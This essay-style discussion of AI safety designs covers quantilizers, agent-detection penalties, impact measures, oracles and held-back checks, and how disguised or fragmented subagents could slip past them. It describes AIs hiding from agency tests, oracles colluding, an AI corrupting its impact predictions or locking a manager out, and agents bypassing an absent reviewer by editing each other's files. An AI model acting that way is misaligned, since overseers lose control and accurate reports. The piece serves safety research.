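The flat cap of 1/q also depends on the form of the condition. An AI that is certain of its utility function gains by not choosing at random, because a random mixture of plans can be the best option only if every plan in it is equally good. The belief about average error removes this incentive. But *infrafunctions and robust optimization* shows that if the AI instead believes that the average squared error is small, the best response boosts each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A plan 30 points above the threshold then gets three times the boost of a plan 10 points above it, so the flat cap no longer applies.

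Carey uses a weaker condition, in which hidden harms in the demonstrated plans may be offset by hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of plans do 100 points of unseen harm and another 1% do 100 points of unseen good. The average unseen effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be choosing only among the harmful plans. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing no longer has its guarantee. The condition on average error avoids this because it doesn't let errors in opposite directions cancel.

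As the commenter objected, the condition simply assumes that harmful optimizers are rare. A calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Let s be the base probability of agent-free plans that do the task well, and let p be the base probability of evasive plans that do it well. Suppose these two kinds of plans score highest.

| q | Chance of doing the task well | Chance of an evasive plan |
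|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10% |

The table uses s = 0.0009 and p = 0.0001. Evasive plans make up a tenth of the successes in every row, because their share, p/(s + p), doesn't depend on q. A milder system picks them less often only because it fails at the task more often. In the earlier warehouse example with a simplicity prior, nearly every success would come from the 500-bit planner rather than the 2,000-bit table. Designers who want both safety and good performance need a base distribution with many good agent-free plans, and increasing q or the penalty doesn't add any.

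### An optimizer with a short output

A more dismissive view treats quantilizers as ordinary optimizers with a limit on their output. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well as a maximizer that chooses from only 100 randomly drawn plans. Naming one plan out of 100 takes about 7 bits, and each halving of q adds another bit. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the best plan that fits into 7 bits has a base probability of very roughly 1 in 100. A quantilizer with a somewhat smaller q must therefore pick that plan or one that scores at least as well.

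If this is right, a quantilizer has the same weakness as any AI that designers try to contain by restricting its output. A few bits can do great harm if something powerful is already set up to act on them. "Give the contractor's new system full control" could easily be one option out of 100.

But the argument compares performance, and similar performance can come with different risks. A maximizer that chooses from 100 random plans has at most a 100 × p chance of finding an evasive one, which is the same as the quantilizer's bound. A maximizer that chooses from the 100 shortest instructions will always pick the dangerous one if it scores best. If the base distribution is a simplicity prior, a short instruction also has a high base probability, so the quantilizer is hardly any safer. If the base distribution is a record of what people have done, p/q can stay small even for a short instruction,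 because almost nobody may ever have given it.

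## Costs that do not depend on recognizing an agent

Every form of evasion discussed so far works by getting a low score from the part of the penalty that judges agency. Designers could drop that judgement and penalize plans for something else, such as their influence on the world, or limit which plans the AI can propose. In principle, a scheduler split into 300 scripts would then be penalized as much as the same scheduler in a single box, because the two have the same effects.

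### The part of the world most worth knowing about

Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* defines the agent as the part of a snapshot of the world that is most valuable to know about, or most valuable to change. For example, in a snapshot taken just after someone switches on an AI far more capable than any human, the AI would be the most useful thing to know about for predicting the future.

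He defines "valuable" by imagining an observer whose only goal is to gather resources. It reads the whole snapshot but can pass only a little information to an active copy of itself. Almost all other agents use up resources the copy wants, so the message would almost certainly mention a powerful rival. In a second version, the observer can alter a few facts in the snapshot, and its choices show what matters most.

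In an invented example of the second version, the copy would gather 100 units of resources if the observer changed nothing, 103 if the observer cancelled a coming storm, and 140 if the observer deleted a rival planner in the warehouse, so the storm's importance is 3 and the planner's is 40. If the planner is split into ten scripts and needs all of them, deleting any one stops it. Each script then has an importance of 40, even though a test for agency would not flag any of them. But if every script has a backup, deleting a single script achieves nothing, so its importance is zero. The observer would have to try deleting groups of scripts, which brings back the search through an enormous number of groups. Engineers add backups for ordinary reasons, so a plan could escape the penalty by accident.

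Armstrong considered how an AI might deliberately hide from the test. It could compute a cryptographic hash of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and base its behaviour on the resulting number. Because a hash changes completely when its input changes slightly, every atom would become important and the AI would no longer stand out. Armstrong's answer is to imagine the same world without the AI. The atoms' positions are no longer important in that world, which shows that they were important only because of the AI.

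The AI might instead create many independent subagents, so that no single place is especially important. Armstrong would then look for strong, central importance that later disperses. As the snapshot moves forward in time, importance gathers around the events leading up to the AI's creation and peaks when someone switches it on or it escapes. A sudden drop afterwards suggests that the AI either failed or handed its importance to a subagent. The test could also show whether the AI still controls the subagent, because if it does, changing the original AI's goal would still be worth a lot to the observer.

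This reply suits a powerful AI better than a mild optimizer. Armstrong says a good satisficer should never register as a powerful agent, so there may be no central peak to disperse. The moment when the mild optimizer picks its plan would still stand out if the plan had large effects. Designers could penalize each plan according to the importance of that moment, but this is close to penalizing impact, and Armstrong describes his test as reduced impact run in reverse.

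A disguised subagent is also important before it does anything, because importance depends on what will happen later. Armstrong's observer can read everything in the snapshot, including the code that the scheduling box will run when real orders arrive. Designers who had only trial results could not predict that the box's behavior would change then, so for them it would be no more important than the timetable it prints.

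One commenter thought the definition was really about "powerful things". Armstrong had already conceded that it doesn't exactly identify agents, but anything it picked out by mistake would also have to be very important. A penalty based on this definition might be far larger for a plan to build a flood barrier than for a plan to build a weak agent, so designers would have to exempt the large effects they wanted.

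### A hundred doors

In January 2016 Armstrong sketched a measure based on how much information a system must process to succeed. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy will fall asleep a few seconds before an announcement gives the paperclip's location, but it can first program a simple robot to open a door.

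If the robot picks a door at random, it gets the paperclip 1% of the time, but if it processes the announcement, it succeeds 100% of the time. The gap is evidence that the robot uses information Clippy did not have when it wrote the program. Armstrong suggested calibrating the bottom of the scale with prepared actions, such as choosing a random door, and the top with a robot that Clippy controls directly. A robot that understood the announcement half the time and otherwise guessed would succeed 50.5% of the time, halfway up the scale.

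This scale handles fragmentation well, because the success rate would be the same if the robot's microphone, speech recognizer and motor were three separate machines. A frozen policy would also score highly, because the robot can follow one fixed rule for turning announcements into doors. But a lift that goes to whichever floor a passenger names would score highly too, because the scale measures the use of new information, which is much more common than planning.

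Armstrong graded harder tasks by adding a guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, and one with a giant cannon only has to shoot where the guard stands. A robot with neither has to bargain with, seduce or trick the guard. These methods take different amounts of information processing. The bomb takes the least, so a penalty based on information processing would be smallest for the most violent plan.

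The scale also doesn't help against disguise, because a robot could choose doors at random whenever a tester made the announcement. Armstrong himself thought the approach would probably fail "without something more".

### Charging for influence

Reduced-impact methods penalize changes to the world, whatever causes them. Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that these methods keep subagents from having much influence without forbidding them or requiring the AI to destroy them. The AI must limit its total effect, so it gains nothing by acting through something else.

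Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

U = u − μ × R

The impact penalty has the same formula as the agent-creation penalty, with impact R in place of the detected-agent cost and μ as the weight. The task's utility u has an upper limit but R does not, so no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. R is defined using an imagined setup in which a signal must pass through an unstable gas to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance of failing. The AI compares its forecast of the world if the signal arrives (X) with its forecast if it doesn't (not-X).

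Their "twenty billion questions" measure, one of the three that Armstrong later compared, uses a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and R is the largest change in any cell's probability:

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | not X)|

As a toy case with one variable, suppose local delivery prices have a 30% chance of ending the year high if the AI stays off. A plan to rearrange the shelves raises this to 32%, so R is 0.02. A plan that puts a maximizer in charge raises it to 95%, so R is 0.65 whether the maximizer is one program or 300 scripts.

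Naiff and Goel (2023) also conclude, in *Low-impact agency*, that it is irrelevant whether the AI creates a subagent when a measure depends only on the state of the world. Subagents are a greater problem for measures of the AI's own abilities, such as the attainable-utility penalty. They add that an AI that gains power can still have more impact under the twenty-billion-questions constraint.

The formula has its own weakness when there are very many cells. Suppose a million cells are equally likely and a plan moves all the probability to a different million. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero even though the future is completely different. Adding up the changes across all the cells would detect the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for softer versions of the formula.

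Someone also has to choose the variables used to measure impact. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which would shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, this effect would be far larger than that of killing every human, so a measure of impact needs some information about what people care about.

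### Small influences that add up

A plan can't avoid the penalty by splitting its optimizer into parts, but several plans with small individual impacts can have a large combined impact. If the chance of high delivery prices starts at 30% and thirty AIs each carry out a plan that raises it by 2 percentage points, it reaches 90%. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but call this a patch. Indifference would remove a motive to coordinate, but the effects could still add up by chance.

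"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes how two low-impact AIs could together aim a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI outputs the x-coordinate and the other outputs the y-coordinate. Each considers only worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts as having a low impact. In reality both are on and the laser hits. The example was meant to show a benefit, but it also shows that two parts can pass separate impact tests and have a huge joint effect.

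When one AI carries out a series of plans, a stepwise baseline lets small effects accumulate without limit, while the plain inaction baseline counts them together. But Naiff and Goel point out that the inaction baseline gives the AI a reason to reverse its earlier effects, even if people have come to rely on them.

### When influence is hard to forecast

The AI calculates R from its own predictions, so a disguised subagent that it mistakes for a device adds nothing to R. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately ignore effects that nobody could predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, whose vote then decides a close election. Ignoring that effect seems right. But a mild optimizer may also be unable to predict much of what a more capable successor would do, so the measure could ignore some of the successor's effects too.

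An AI might also change its prediction system to get a lower R. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because false beliefs about impact would free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world. This incentive matters less for a quantilizer, which doesn't search for ways to lower R, but it could still draw a plan that happens to corrupt the predictions.

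Armstrong considered undetectability the most promising approach to the subagent problem. Under this measure, an AI has a low impact if an ideal reasoner looking back after, say, 50 years would need a large share of all the available evidence to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. To keep its impact low, the AI would have to erase its traces, presumably including any surviving subagent. But a subagent might still do a great deal of harm before cleaning up after itself within the 50 years.

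Armstrong worried about this kind of loophole. Reduced impact doesn't remove subagents, so if the definition of influence is faulty, they can still exploit it.

The AI could lose much of its capability. With a very large μ it does nothing, so designers would lower μ until it did something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might take a million steps through the "do nothing" range, and that the next step could skip the safe range and produce dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe range at all, because news that the AI had done anything could influence economic policy or the development of AI.

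### Boundaries around the familiar

The commenter who thought that simplicity priors would be full of optimizers also suggested a remedy based on the mathematics in *infrafunctions and robust optimization*. An infrafunction scores a plan by its worst case over a set of utility functions. The commenter would draw simple boundaries around familiar states of the world and familiar policies. When a plan crosses a boundary, the set includes much worse possibilities, so the plan's score drops.

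Suppose the true utility can be at most 0.1 below the AI's estimate in familiar states, but up to 10 below it elsewhere.

| Plan | Estimated utility | Chance of unfamiliar states | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the shelves | 0.60 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Install a powerful planner | 0.95 | 5% | 0.36 |

The planner loses even though nobody has classified it as an agent. The commenter argued that an infrafunction can cover optimizers that a plan creates if it treats their actions like the AI's own, or if it relies mostly on unfamiliar states as a warning. The commenter also thought that an AI that randomizes because it plans for the worst case would build successors that randomize for the same reason.

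Splitting the planner into scripts doesn't help if it still leads to unfamiliar states, but simple boundaries can miss unusual combinations. If each boundary limits one quantity, a fragmented plan could keep prices, stock and staffing within their usual ranges while combining them in a new way. More detailed boundaries would catch this, but the commenter wanted simple ones so that an AI could learn them from relatively few examples.

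Unlike the other measures, this approach counts ignorance about a plan against it, which helps against disguise. A strange new machine gets a low score even if every test suggests that it is harmless. But many evasive plans would consist of ordinary engineering, such as a frozen model with a test mode. Such a plan could stay inside the boundaries around policies, and the designers would again depend on a forecast of the states it leads to.

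The commenter also named a drawback, which is that people can lower the score too if it depends on everything that happens. If the manager has a 4% chance of trying a completely new layout, the shelf plan's score falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and the AI could restore it by locking the manager out of the layout software. Scoring only the AI's own policy would largely avoid this incentive, but would also ignore what its successors do. The commenter thought the problem was unavoidable, because a score that covers the consequences of created optimizers easily extends to all other consequences.

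Another reader questioned using the worst case, since a single extreme utility function can determine the result, and asked whether the worst 10% of possibilities could be used instead. That would make the AI less timid, but also less cautious about outcomes that are disastrous under only a few of the functions.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Designers can also restrict what the AI can say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people have already checked. The most extreme version answers one question with yes or no. A low-bandwidth oracle can't create a subagent unless some answer on the list would lead to one.

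Fragmentation becomes possible again when the AI gives several answers. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. They would have checked the 32 possible messages for each half, but not the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles could collude by giving answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. One oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about later rewards, so its reward has to depend only on the current question. With two oracles, the designers should check and reward the first oracle's answer before they run the second oracle, which works only if they can verify half an answer.

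The list does not protect against a disguised subagent that is already on it. If one of the options is "install the new scheduling box", its safety depends on whoever inspected the box. The oracle can also make some answers come true by giving them, as when it predicts that a share price will rise and investors rush to buy.

Five bits let the AI choose among 32 options, whereas the earlier warehouse loop chose among 1,024 every morning. The AI also can't propose anything that people haven't thought of. It can still help with questions whose answers are hard to grade. For example, it might choose a research project from a list, and the funders could support both that project and a random one, then reward the AI for the difference between the two.

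### Approving the parts

A looser restriction would let the AI design its own plans from approved components. In the warehouse, the approved list might include conveyors, sorting programs and spreadsheets, but no trained networks. This would exclude many disguised subagents, because designers could refuse any component they couldn't read. It would do little against fragmentation, because almost any list would include a counter, a formula and a program that keeps the higher of two numbers, which together form the warehouse loop. Requiring approval for connections between components would be more effective, but even 50 components have 1,225 possible pairs to review.

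Gillen (2025) proposes a similar check on plans in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. The designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways and hold back some of the requirements while the AI makes its plan. If the plan fails the held-back requirements, the AI shuts down. For a request to bring coffee, these requirements could include using the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee in the cupboard. In a harder task, one requirement is that no part of the plan builds microscopic machines that can copy themselves.

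Shutting down when a plan fails the check lets through fewer evasive plans than drawing another plan. In the earlier example, redrawing raised the share of evasive plans from 4.5% to 31%. Shutting down would keep it at 4.5% of attempts, though 85.5% of attempts would produce nothing. This advantage disappears if the designers try again after each shutdown. Gillen similarly warns that reworking the goal until a plan passes amounts to training on the check. A planner with information about the check may also treat it as an obstacle.

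A commenter objected that people want AI to find unexpected solutions, and that a requirement based on what designers expect a solution to look like rules those out. Gillen replied that the held-back requirements should contain only things the designers really want. That answer works for a requirement like "don't make a loud noise", but a list of approved parts mostly reflects what designers expect, and a much better scheduler might need a part that nobody has approved yet.

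### Tests on current systems

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that applied any of these measures to plans that create subagents. Gillen's proposal included no test, and the closest recent work concerns AI agents that already exist.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards for language model agents that resemble these restrictions. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Limits on individual agents can still fail when agents act together. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark, agents got around an unavailable reviewer by changing files for one another, without exceeding their own file permissions.

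Larger penalties may not be enough either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied the penalties for bad outcomes from zero to 20 times their usual size while models looked for loopholes in rules. It also tested training methods that restrain a model's behaviour, and reports that these narrowed or slowed the models' exploration but did not fundamentally change what the models were optimizing.
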